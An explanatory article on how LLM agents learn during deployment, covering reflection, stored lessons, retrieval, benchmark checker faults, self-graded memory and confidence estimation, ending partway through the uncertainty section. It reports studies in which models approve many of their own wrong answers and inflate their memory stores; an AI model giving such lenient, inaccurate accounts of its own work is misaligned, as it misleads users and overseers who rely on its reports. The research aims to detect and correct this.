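# How LLM agents learn while in use: reflection, uncertainty estimates, questions to people and stored lessons

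## What it means for an agent to learn while it is in use

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions, write code and follow instructions. An agent is a language model that acts in steps, through tools or inside an environment such as a web browser, and receives the result of each step before taking the next. In *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example of booking a flight. A language model can explain how to book one, while an agent can fill in the forms on the airline's website and complete the purchase.

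Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The weights usually stay the same after that, so an agent can make the same mistake on its thousandth task as on its first. Test-time learning is an attempt to prevent this through lasting changes in an agent's behaviour that come from the tasks it handles after deployment. "Test time" is the field's name for the period when a trained model is in use.

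### One expense claim through the loop

An agent might file expense claims for a company's staff. An employee forwards the receipts, and the agent reads them, fills in the finance department's web form and submits the claim. For months, a restaurant bill has needed only a date and an amount. Then the finance department starts requiring the guests' names as well for any meal above 50 euros, but nobody updates the agent's instructions.

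The agent files a claim for an 84-euro dinner the old way, and it comes back rejected because attendee information is missing. The record of everything the agent saw, did and got back during this attempt is called the trajectory. The rejection is an outcome signal, which is any evidence the agent receives of how a task went. Outcome signals can also be test results, star ratings, a colleague's corrections or a second model's verdict. This rejection arrives within seconds and points to the cause, but other signals are less helpful. For example, a claim may clear the form and then fail an audit six weeks later.

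In the next step, reflection, the model reads the trajectory and its outcome and writes down what to do differently. The natural note, "Meals need guest names", would be wrong, because one rejected dinner cannot show whether the rule covers every meal, only dinners, or only bills above some amount. An agent that estimates its own uncertainty reasonably well would have low confidence in this note. It could keep the note anyway, or it could take a little of someone's time and ask. Suppose it asks, and a finance clerk replies that the rule applies above 50 euros, took effect on 1 October, and counts colleagues as guests.

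The agent writes this down as a lesson, a piece of text or code meant to guide later tasks, and saves it in its knowledge store, which holds such lessons outside the model's weights. A week later, another employee submits a 62-euro lunch expense. The agent searches the store before it acts, finds the lesson and lists the guests on the first attempt.

The agent's handling of the lunch counts as learning. If it had only added the names and resubmitted the dinner, it would have finished that task but been no better prepared for the next one. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, noting that extra computation on one query may produce a better answer but usually leaves nothing behind for the next. By this standard, Reflexion (2023), a famous early method, does not count as learning. It has an agent write a critique of its failed attempt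 and read it before trying again. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026) classes it as adaptation across retries of a single task, with nothing carried over to other tasks.

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) adds two conditions to persistence. The change must come from the agent's own experience, and the agent must do some of its learning on its own initiative, for instance by exploring or reflecting. The survey applies all three conditions loosely because few existing systems would meet them strictly.

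An agent can also have a memory without learning from experience. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) separates conversational recall from experience reuse. In its example, an agent that has solved a quadratic equation may be able to look up that solution, or it may have kept the quadratic formula, which works on other equations too. The expense agent could likewise store the fact that the dinner cost 84 euros or the rule that such dinners need guest names. Companies have begun to sell the second kind of memory. Business Standard reported in September 2026 that Microsoft was adding "procedural memory" to its agent service, which analyses past runs for successful patterns and missing steps and turns what it finds into procedures. In customer service, such a procedure might list the checks that come before a refund.

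### The update in symbols

A compact way to write the loop comes from He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance*, who built an agent called ARIA for identity checks at a payment service:

Θᵢ₊₁ = f(Θᵢ, xᵢ, ŷᵢ, qᵢ, hᵢ)

- Θᵢ is the agent's state just before task *i*: everything that can change and that affects later decisions. In ARIA this is essentially the knowledge store.
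- xᵢ is the input, here the dinner receipt and the request to file it.
- ŷᵢ is the agent's prediction, or more generally what it produced: the form without guest names. The hat marks it as the agent's own output, which may differ from the correct one.
- qᵢ is the question the agent put to a person, and hᵢ is the answer. When the agent asks nothing, both are empty.
- f is the update procedure that turns all of this into the next state, Θᵢ₊₁, which now contains the lesson about guests.

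The agent's output on each task depends on both the input and the current state: ŷᵢ = π(xᵢ; Θᵢ), where π is the agent's decision rule. Each question uses part of a query budget B, which covers the whole stream of tasks. Within that budget, the designer looks for the π, f and asking policy that give the highest total score.

He and colleagues wrote this formula for an agent that human experts tell whether it was right, so it has no separate symbol for the rejection message. The simplest fix is to let hᵢ stand for any response from a person or the environment. In Wei and colleagues' version, each new memory entry combines the input, the output and a feedback term, such as whether the agent completed the task. Gao and colleagues define f more broadly, so that it can rewrite any part of the agent, including its tools and the order in which its components run. None of these update rules guarantees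 improvement, since an f that stored the wrong lesson, such as "finance no longer needs receipts", would also fit the notation.

### Context, store and weights

The change from Θᵢ to Θᵢ₊₁ must be stored in the context window, an external knowledge store or the model's weights. The context window holds the text available to the model during the current session, including its instructions, the receipts and the steps so far. An external knowledge store may be as simple as a folder of text files. The comparison below draws on Hou and colleagues and on *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026).

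| Where the change lives | How long it lasts | Cost of writing | Can a person read it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Until the session ends | Lowest | Yes | Hard limit on length; the model uses very long contexts unevenly |
| Knowledge store | Across sessions | Low | Yes | Helps only when a search brings up the right entry |
| Weights | Permanently, unless later training overwrites it | Highest | Hardly | New training can damage old abilities |

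Most work on test-time learning leaves the model's weights unchanged, although a smaller line of research adjusts them during use, sometimes only temporarily. The most common reason for leaving them unchanged is the resources that retraining requires. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which describes an agent that writes and repairs its own skills, cites the data and computing power that continual retraining would need. Another reason is that training a network on new material can overwrite what it learned before, a problem that researchers have documented since 1989 and call catastrophic interference or forgetting. Hou and colleagues cite experiments on models of one to seven billion parameters in which reasoning, reading comprehension and specialist knowledge all declined with further training, and declined more in the larger models. Those models are all small by present standards, so the size of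 the effect may not carry over to today's larger ones.

External stores are also easier to control. Even Xu and colleagues, who criticize the approach, call them "reversible, auditable, and safe to deploy". If the finance department drops its guest rule in January, somebody can delete a line from the store, which would not be possible if training had spread the rule across billions of weights.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, defines the general update as a change to both the weights θ and the outside state s, based on experience e: (θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ). When the weights are frozen, the result is (θₙ, sₙ₊₁), so everything the agent has learned is in s.

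Xu and colleagues think that people describe this arrangement too generously. They compare the store to a diary, which a person must consult at the right moment, whereas a lesson the person has absorbed is available everywhere. Each session starts from the same weights however large the store grows, so without the store the agent is only as competent as it was on the first day.

They also offer a theorem. Take k basic concepts that can occur in pairs, so that there are k(k − 1)/2 possible combinations, and suppose the frozen model, given relevant examples from the store, gets a share ᾱ of unseen combinations right. To reach an overall accuracy of 1 − δ, the store must then hold at least

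(1 − δ − ᾱ) / (1 − ᾱ) × k(k − 1)/2

worked examples. With 20 concepts there are 190 pairs. If the model handles 60% of new pairs correctly and the target is 90%, the store needs at least 143 of them. The number grows with the square of k. A suitable trained learner needs a number of examples that depends on how complicated the underlying rule is, and for simple rules that can be far fewer.

Xu and colleagues note that their argument depends on ᾱ staying below the target, and that a rule stated in the context can raise ᾱ enough to close the gap. The theorem therefore matters little for the expense agent, because one sentence from the clerk covers every future meal, and a capable model can apply it without having seen each combination of restaurant and guest. The objection is stronger where the work depends on patterns that nobody has managed to put into words. The experiments that Xu and colleagues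 review support different conclusions depending on the task, and they acknowledge that their own proposal has not been tested on a frontier model with equal computing power on both sides.

### Finding the right lesson

An agent can fit a dozen stored lessons into its context, but with thousands it has to select, usually by embedding similarity. An embedding model turns text into a long list of numbers, and texts with related content get similar lists. The system computes a list for every stored lesson and for the incoming task, then compares each lesson's list with the task's, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means little relation. The simplest agent that Wei and colleagues test retrieves the k past tasks with the highest scores. When ARIA receives a new rule, it retrieves every older rule whose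 similarity to the new one is above a set threshold, to check whether the two conflict.

Similarly worded texts can describe different situations, which is a familiar weakness of retrieval by similarity. *Memento-Skills* illustrates this with an invented dialogue in which an engineer complains that a customer's question about a refund retrieved an old case about a password reset, with a cosine similarity of 0.91. "Dinner in Lyon with a client, 84 euros" and "Dinner in Lyon, travelling alone, 84 euros" are nearly the same text, but only the first dinner has guests to list. Retrieval can also miss a relevant rule because its wording is different. For example, a rule filed under "hospitality" may rank low for a receipt that shows six pizzas.

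### ALFWorld and WebArena

Much of the evidence on learning agents comes from two test environments. One is *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), which turns simulated household chores into text games. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) prints the opening of a typical game, in which the agent is in a room with an armchair and a coffee table and is asked to put a pillow in the armchair. The agent replies with short commands such as go to, take, put, open, heat and clean. There are six types of task, such as heating an object and then putting it somewhere, or finding two objects of the same kind. The collection has 3,553 training tasks, 140 test tasks in rooms familiar from training and 134 in new rooms. When a command fails, the agent sees only "Nothing happens" and has to work out why. Because the same six types of task recur,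 a lesson about using a microwave in one task has a fair chance of helping in a later one.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) contains working copies of four kinds of website: an online shop, a discussion forum, a GitLab site for software projects and the back office of a web store. It also includes a map, a calculator, a scratchpad and reference works. Everything runs on the researchers' own machines, and a script resets it to the same starting state. The 812 tasks come from 241 templates with blanks for details such as the name of a site. The checker compares texts when a task calls for an answer, in some cases using GPT-4 to judge meaning. A program inspects the result when a task calls for an action, for example to see whether an order now exists. People completed 78.24% of the tasks, and the best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41%. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the gap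 mainly shows where the field started. The templates matter more for learning, because there are only 3.3 tasks per template on average and some of what looks like general know-how may be help with near-repeats.

The checkers also make mistakes. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reviews 229 WebArena tasks, out of 684, that agents on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro had all failed. About 134 of them were faulty, 75 in the task or its reference answer and 59 in the scoring. One common fault was requiring an exact match without telling the agent to return only the answer. An audited release, WebArena-Verified, corrects reference answers and uses deterministic checks, and *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) adopts it for that reason. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) covers a smaller selection of the tasks. Its human reviewers go through every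 failed run and change the verdict only where the evidence shows that the agent did the job. Besides lowering the score, a faulty checker can mislead an agent that uses the verdict as its outcome signal, because a correct run marked as a failure may lead it to write a lesson against the right procedure.

Researchers can turn either environment into a test of learning over time by presenting the tasks in sequence and keeping the store between them, as Wei and colleagues do with ALFWorld. The household's rules never change, so a good result shows that an agent can accumulate know-how under fixed rules, which is easier than keeping up with changing ones, such as those of a finance department. *Continual Learning Exam* is closer to office work. Its 120 tasks each have five levels, later levels build on earlier ones, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. With the weights frozen,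 memory kept across tasks, and one revision allowed after feedback, the best system, Claude Code running the recent model Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the levels. This pass rate reflects both what the agent learned during the test and what the model could already do. Separating the two requires a no-memory baseline, in which the same agent does the same tasks with nothing carried over between them.

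## Reflection: turning the outcome of a task into a written lesson

The expense agent's rejected claim was easy to reflect on because the finance department's message already contained half of the lesson. Many tasks give far less feedback, perhaps only the word "failed" after thirty steps, and the model must then work out which step caused the failure before it can write a useful lesson. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

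### The Reflexion procedure

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, divided the work among an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model that writes about it. One language model can fill all three roles under different prompts, and a hand-written rule can replace the evaluator. The procedure has four steps:

1. The actor works through the task and leaves a trajectory.
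2. The evaluator turns the trajectory into a score, often just success or failure.
3. The self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections, then writes a few sentences about what went wrong and what to do instead.
4. The environment resets, and the actor tries again with those sentences in its context.

The steps repeat until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out. Shinn and colleagues kept only the last one to three reflections to stay within the context limits of their models. The agent in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) also uses this design, keeping at most three reflections and dropping the oldest first.

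In one of their ALFWorld games, a reflection helps the agent succeed even though it explains the earlier failure incorrectly. The agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searches the drawers, finds a mug and a lamp together on desk 1, and picks up the mug. Then it issues a command to go to desk 1, where it already is, and gets "Nothing happens". It moves to desk 2 and tries twice to use a lamp that is not there. In its reflection, the model says it failed because it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and also notes that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second attempt, the agent goes straight to desk 1, again takes the mug first, and switches on the lamp. Knowing the lamp's location helped it succeed, and the order had not mattered, but the success gave the agent no reason to correct its explanation.

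A GPT-3 agent that reflected between attempts solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld games within 12 rounds. The same agent with retries but no reflections stopped improving after the sixth or seventh round and finished about 22 percentage points lower. The evaluator used a crude rule that triggered a reflection if the same action had brought the same response more than three times, or if the attempt had passed 30 actions.

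The gains on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, are harder to interpret because the agent was told which answers were wrong. GPT-4, given the relevant passages, rose from 68% to 80% on 100 questions. Between attempts, a program compared each answer with the reference answer and told the agent whether it was right, a check that an agent in ordinary use seldom has. The agent never saw the reference answer, but it retried only the questions it had got wrong, so it could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. On the same benchmark, Shinn and colleagues found that reflections did 8 points better than simply showing the agent the record of its last attempt. Writing an explanation therefore seems to add something beyond the raw record, at least when the agent knows that it failed.

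### What later methods changed

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses no feedback from an environment. One model writes a draft, criticizes it and rewrites it for up to four rounds, with all earlier drafts and comments in its context. GPT-4 improved from 15% to 45% on a task that required it to fit 20 to 30 given words into its text. On mathematical word problems it improved only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and the older GPT-3.5 did not improve. A wrong step in a calculation can look just like a correct one, which makes it harder to spot than a missing word. ChatGPT commented "everything looks good" on 94% of its own solutions. The gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, so the models could fix some mistakes that they had not found on their own.

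Specific criticism also helped ChatGPT more than generic criticism when it had to reverse the sentiment of a text. It scored 43.2 with specific criticism, 31.2 with generic criticism and 0 with none.

Reflection can also come before the action. In *Devil's Advocate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the agent chooses an action and then has to complete the sentence "If your answer above is not correct, instead, the next action should be:". It saves the alternatives and carries out its first choice. If the result does not serve the current subtask, it returns to the earlier page and tries an alternative. In one example, the agent has to find the colour of a picture frame that a customer bought in November 2022, and the order history lists three orders from that month. If the order it opens has no picture frame, it can go back and open another without restarting the task.

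On WebArena, this agent, with GPT-4, completed 23.5% of the tasks, 3.5 percentage points more than earlier methods that also worked without examples. It needed 45% fewer attempts and changes of plan. Going back works well when the agent is reading web pages, but it can't take back an expense claim it has sent to the finance department. Before such steps, it would have to compare the alternatives.

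Reflexion, Self-Refine and *Devil's Advocate* all help with the current task. *ExpeL* (2023) describes how to draw lessons for other tasks from a pool of trajectories. A model compares a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, because the difference may point to the cause. It also reads batches of successes from different tasks, which may share a useful habit. Each time, it is given the current list of insights and returns a revised one. For the expense agent, comparing a rejected dinner claim with its accepted version would make the missing guest names stand out.

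An insight of this kind is a single rule. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, contrasts it with a workflow, which is a sequence of actions such as opening the form, choosing a category, entering the amount, listing the guests and attaching the receipt. In *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024), a model reads past trajectories and the instructions behind them, then writes out the workflows they contain. These go into the agent's memory, usually as part of its standing instructions. A short workflow can become a step in a longer one.

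This method raised success rates on WebArena, but *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) points out that it learns only from successes. An expense agent using it would eventually have a workflow that includes a guest field, but no note that claims without one are rejected. The agent might then leave out the field the first time the form looked different.

ReasoningBank (Ouyang et al., 2025) writes lessons from failures as well as successes. The agent judges whether its run succeeded, and the system then picks one of two instructions for writing the lesson. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reprints the instruction for failures, which tells the model to "reflect and think why the trajectory failed" and to write up to three memory items on how to prevent the failure. Each item has a title, a sentence on when to use it and one to three sentences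 of advice. The instruction assumes that the run did fail and that something in the run caused the failure, and either assumption can be wrong.

### What different outcome signals contribute

Shinn and colleagues ran a small experiment that separates the effect of reflection from the effect of the feedback it draws on. GPT-4 had to solve 50 hard programming problems in Rust. In the full method, it wrote its own tests, ran them, reflected on the failures and revised its code.

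| | No reflection | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 60% | 52% |
| Self-written tests | 60% | 68% |

With 50 problems, 8 percentage points is only four solutions, so the exact sizes of the differences mean little, but the pattern is still informative. Without tests, the model had no way to check whether its code already worked, so it kept revising and broke some correct programs. When it had tests but no written explanation, it failed to fix the errors the tests revealed.

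Tests can also be wrong. On HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, a similar set, it lowered the score from 80% to 77%. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to false passes. Among programs that passed all the tests GPT-4 had written for them, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. A false pass does more damage than a false failure because it ends the loop, whereas after a false failure the model may identify the test as faulty and leave the code alone. If the agent also writes lessons, a false pass stores a faulty solution as an example to follow.

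Errors from the environment are more reliable evidence of a mistake than tests the agent writes itself, but they vary in how detailed they are. A Rust compiler that rejects a program usually gives the line and the reason, while ALFWorld's "Nothing happens" gives neither. The greater weakness is that many mistakes produce no error. For example, a database query that adds up the wrong column still runs and returns a number.

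People can judge qualities that no program checks, such as whether a reply is engaging or a piece of code is readable. Madaan and colleagues used blind human comparisons for those tasks, but only to measure the results, not as feedback to the model. GPT-4's preferences correlated with the human ones at 68 to 82%, depending on the task, so a model can only roughly replace a human rater. A rating also usually covers the whole result, so an agent drawing a lesson from it has to guess which step earned it. An employee who gives the expense agent five stars has probably not checked whether the claim would pass an audit.

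A model's own verdict is easy to get and always available, which explains its popularity. The evidence from 2023 is discouraging for tasks with a right answer that the model cannot check. Huang, Chen and colleagues titled their paper that year "Large language models cannot self-correct reasoning yet", and the results from Rust and the word problems agree with that finding. All of these models are now far out of date. Later work has moved from single answers to agents that store their verdicts, so one mistaken verdict can affect many tasks.

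Even a reliable signal does not guarantee a useful reflection. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Shinn and colleagues stopped testing their agent on 100 shopping requests after four rounds because it was not improving. It needed to try quite different search terms, but its reflections did not suggest any. The small open model StarChat-beta scored 26% on HumanEval both with and without Reflexion.

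### When an agent grades its own memories

Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, studied what happens when self-assigned grades go into a knowledge store. Each entry holds a question, the agent's answer and a grade *r*, which is 1 if the model judged its answer correct and 0 if not. Let *U* be the truth on the same scale. Their main measure is leniency, the share of wrong answers that the model approved:

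leniency = Pr(*r* = 1 | *U* = 0)

On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The reference grading differed between the models, so these rates can't be used to rank them. All three models have since had successors, but GPT-5.4 was a leading model in March 2026, so the problem was not limited to the weak models of 2023. In one store of 300 answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, the model had approved 144, of which only 15 were right. It had therefore approved at least 45% of the wrong answers in that store, well above its 31% average, so the rate can vary a good deal even for a single model.

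Asadolahi and colleagues found that a checker that looked up outside documents graded the Haiku answers more accurately than a stronger judge did. They had three sizes of GPT-5.4 regrade the answers, and the largest one's grades had a correlation of 0.29 with the truth, against 0.76 for the checker's. GPT-5.4 also tended to err on the same answers as Haiku (a correlation of 0.31 between their errors, against 0.05 for the checker). When all three GPT-5.4 judges agreed, they were right only 21% of the time.

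The researchers then lowered the grades of entries that each judge doubted. The correlation between stored grade and truth rose from 0.22 to 0.32 with the largest GPT-5.4 and to 0.81 with the checker. Models trained on similar text apparently make many of the same mistakes, so a second model's opinion adds little. The comparison covers only factual questions, where looking something up is close to being told the answer, so it probably overstates how well a checker would work for an agent doing office work.

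Wrong entries can also produce further wrong entries. Suppose that a share *p* of the entries the agent trusts are wrong, and that its error rate on new tasks rises with *p*:

*e*(*p*) = *e*₀ + κ*p*

Here *e*₀ is the error rate with a clean store, and κ measures how strongly bad entries affect new work. A wrong answer earns the agent's trust with probability ℓ (the leniency), and a correct one with probability *s*. The share of wrong entries among newly trusted ones is then

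*q*(*p*) = *e*(*p*)ℓ / [*e*(*p*)ℓ + (1 − *e*(*p*))*s*]

and the store settles where *q*(*p*) = *p*. Asadolahi and colleagues measured these quantities with an agent that writes database queries for BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions. They do not name the model. They found *e*₀ = 0.32, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.76 and *s* = 0.90. If old errors had no effect on new answers (κ = 0), 28% of the trusted entries would be wrong. With the measured κ the formula gives 45%, and the actual share was 42%. The store thus became substantially worse than the lenient grading alone would make it, but it levelled off and did not collapse.

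The estimate of κ is the least certain part. The agent's error rate was 32% when none of its retrieved entries were wrong and 61% when all of them were. But the agent retrieves entries that resemble the new question, and it may have failed questions resembling earlier failures regardless of what it retrieved. Asadolahi and colleagues found the same relationship within each of BIRD's three difficulty levels, which only partly removes this doubt.

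Their test of a remedy is stronger evidence because it changed only the grades. The method, LUCID, makes the agent treat an entry as unreliable if its query crashed, timed out, returned nothing, gave varying results, or filtered on a name that did not occur in the question (a likely sign of copying from another entry). These checks need no reference answer and no further model call. They missed many wrong entries, but 90% of the entries they flagged were wrong. Flagging helps on average when the share of correct flags exceeds *h*/(*g* + *h*), where *g* is the benefit of demoting a wrong entry and *h* is the harm of demoting a good one. If the two are equal, more than half the flags must be correct.

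Averaged over two task orders, accuracy was 52.4% without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory and 56.9% with LUCID. LUCID beat ordinary self-grading by 1.9 points in one order and 3.9 in the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Self-graded memory did slightly better than no memory even though 42% of its trusted entries were wrong. Self-grading appears to lose some of the benefit a memory store could provide, and whether it leaves the agent better or worse off depends on how often answers that look right are correct.

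### Lessons from chance outcomes

An accurate outcome signal can still produce a bad lesson, because sound decisions sometimes fail by chance. Suppose the expense agent can submit claims through the web form, which works 85% of the time, or by email, which works 60% of the time. If the form times out once and the agent concludes that it should use email instead, its next claim is more likely to fail. Psychologists use the term "outcome bias" for the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known beforehand.

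Nakayashiki tested whether models write this error into their lessons. He built 256 synthetic worlds, each with two tools that could do the same routine job, such as sending invoices. A log covered the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool. The better tool had succeeded in 80 to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50 to 70%, so one more success or failure could not change which tool had the better record.

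For each world, a model read a scripted run in which an agent had chosen one of the tools. Nakayashiki assigned the outcome, either a success or a temporary failure such as "upstream temporarily unavailable". The model then wrote a lesson using ReasoningBank's released instructions, slightly adapted to the setting. A fresh session of the same model received the full log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, and named the tool it would call first. The memory item was the lesson from that run, a lesson from the same decision with the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact, or a bare order to use the worse tool. Eleven endpoints (each a model served by a particular provider) gave 90,084 valid answers. Nakayashiki published and timestamped the protocol before running the test, so he could not have chosen the analysis after seeing the results.

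After a chance failure of the better tool, the models chose the worse one in 11.6% of cases when they had the lesson from that failure. With an irrelevant note the figure was 0.4%, and with a lesson from a success it was also 0.4%. To isolate what the lesson added, Nakayashiki compared how far the choice depended on the previous outcome with and without it:

(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

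The first bracket contains the rates after a failure and after a success for models with the matching lesson, and the second contains the same rates for models with the irrelevant note. The 95% interval is 9.7 to 12.6 points. The lesson could not add any information about the tools beyond what was already in the log, so an ideal reader who knew its source would have ignored it.

The same lesson had almost no effect when the previous run had succeeded (0.2%), so changing the choice took both the lesson and a reported failure. Nakayashiki's examples suggest how this happens. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a lesson to try the other backup tool immediately if the first one fails, which is sensible within a single run. At the start of the next run, a fresh session of Qwen cited that advice and began with the worse tool. After a similar failure in another world, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that one failure was "expected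 variance" and recommended keeping the better tool.

In half of the worlds, the log also included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events. The effect was 4.2 points in those worlds and 18.1 points in the others. Without the statement, switching tools is more defensible, since a recent failure could mean that the tool is still broken. Only the 4.2-point effect is therefore clearly a mistake, and the headline figure of 11.6% is too high as a measure of how often the models reasoned badly.

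Lucky successes with the worse tool, by contrast, did little harm. Models chose that tool again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. Nakayashiki suggests that the failure instruction may explain the difference, because it calls for a cause and a recovery procedure even when there was nothing to correct. Another possible explanation is that the agent in the scripted runs gave a reason when it chose the better tool but not when it chose the worse one.

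He also tried two changes to the writing instructions. In one, he added a three-sentence note to ask the model to judge the decision by what was known before the outcome, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. In the other, he replaced the separate instructions for success and failure with a single one, which also let the model write that nothing needed to change. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

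| Model | Irrelevant note | Lesson, released instruction | Lesson, with added note | Lesson, single instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 12.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 15.2 |
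| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 27.7 | 16.0 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3 | 39.1 | 33.1 | 6.6 |
| Average of all 11 | 0.4 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 3.1 |

These recent models differ enough that a method that is safe with one may fail with another. The single instruction did better on average, but it changed two things at once, so it is unclear which one helped. Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4. Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 almost never obeyed the bare order to use the worse tool (0 and 4 of 1,024 answers), yet their own lessons misled them. A developer who tests a memory system only with planted commands would miss this weakness.

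The experiment covers one lesson, which a model reads once before choosing between two tools. Agents with real lesson stores retrieve several lessons at a time and see how their choices turn out, which could dilute a bad lesson or reinforce it. Most agents also lack an authoritative log to check a lesson against, so they might be easier to mislead than the models in this test. Each model read only its own lessons, so the weaker results could come from poor writing or from poor reading. Claude Opus 5.5 did much of the design, programming and drafting, and language models did all the reviews. Counting the answers by a fixed rule leaves little room for bias in the scoring, but nobody has yet repeated the study.

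For an agent in use, the most important gap is that every failure in Nakayashiki's test was a false alarm, so the test doesn't show how either change performs when something really has changed. The expense agent's first sign of the new guest rule was also a single rejection, of a kind of claim that had gone through for months. An instruction that makes a model slower to learn from one bad outcome could have led the agent to treat that rejection as bad luck.

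## Estimating how likely the agent is to be wrong

The first time the expense agent has a dinner claim rejected, the cause could be a temporary fault or a new rule, and what the agent should do next depends on how likely each one is. Uncertainty quantification means putting a number on such doubts. The number is usually a confidence between 0 and 1 for one answer, one action or a whole trajectory.

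### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If an agent gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE) across all levels of confidence, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, measure the size of the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. If the same agent also gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and 60 are right, that bin has no gap, and the ECE is 10 percentage points.

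*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a calibrated confidence figure can still be useless. An agent that gets 70% of its claims right and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its reports which claims to check. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence ranks successes above failures, usually with the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

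The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The 100 answers at 90% confidence have a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. If the confidence had been 70%, matching the share of correct answers, the score would have been 0.21.

### Estimates for a single answer

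A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text, but this penalizes length. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a text of ten tokens gets 0.35 and a text of twenty gets 0.12. Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities removes this effect. A second problem is that the model assigns probabilities to specific wordings, while the user cares about meaning. Lin and colleagues give the example of "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". A model that divides its probability between the two looks unsure even though both give the same answer.

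Token probabilities cost nothing extra, but some providers of leading models don't reliably supply them. *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requested them from GPT-5.4 in a test on live websites and got none for 46% of the calls.

Asking the model how confident it is works with any provider and takes at most one more call, but the answers tend to be too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) that some agents predicted success 77% of the time and achieved it 22% of the time. Predictions made before the work started tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, although the difference was not always significant. Asking the model to look for bugs gave the best calibration. ARIA, the identity-checking agent, also relies on the model's own words, by asking itself questions.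 A variant called P(True) asks the model whether its answer is correct and uses the probability of the word "True" as the confidence, which again requires access to token probabilities.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and measure agreement. Suppose the expense agent has to choose a category for a hotel restaurant bill, and the model answers five times. Three answers mean "meals", in different words, one means "accommodation" and one means "entertainment". The groups have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and their entropy is

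*H* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is the natural one. Five answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, and five with different meanings have an entropy of ln 5, about 1.61. Unlike a simple count of how many answers agree, entropy also depends on how the others divide. If three of the five answers agree, the entropy is about 0.67 when the other two agree with each other and about 0.95 when they don't.

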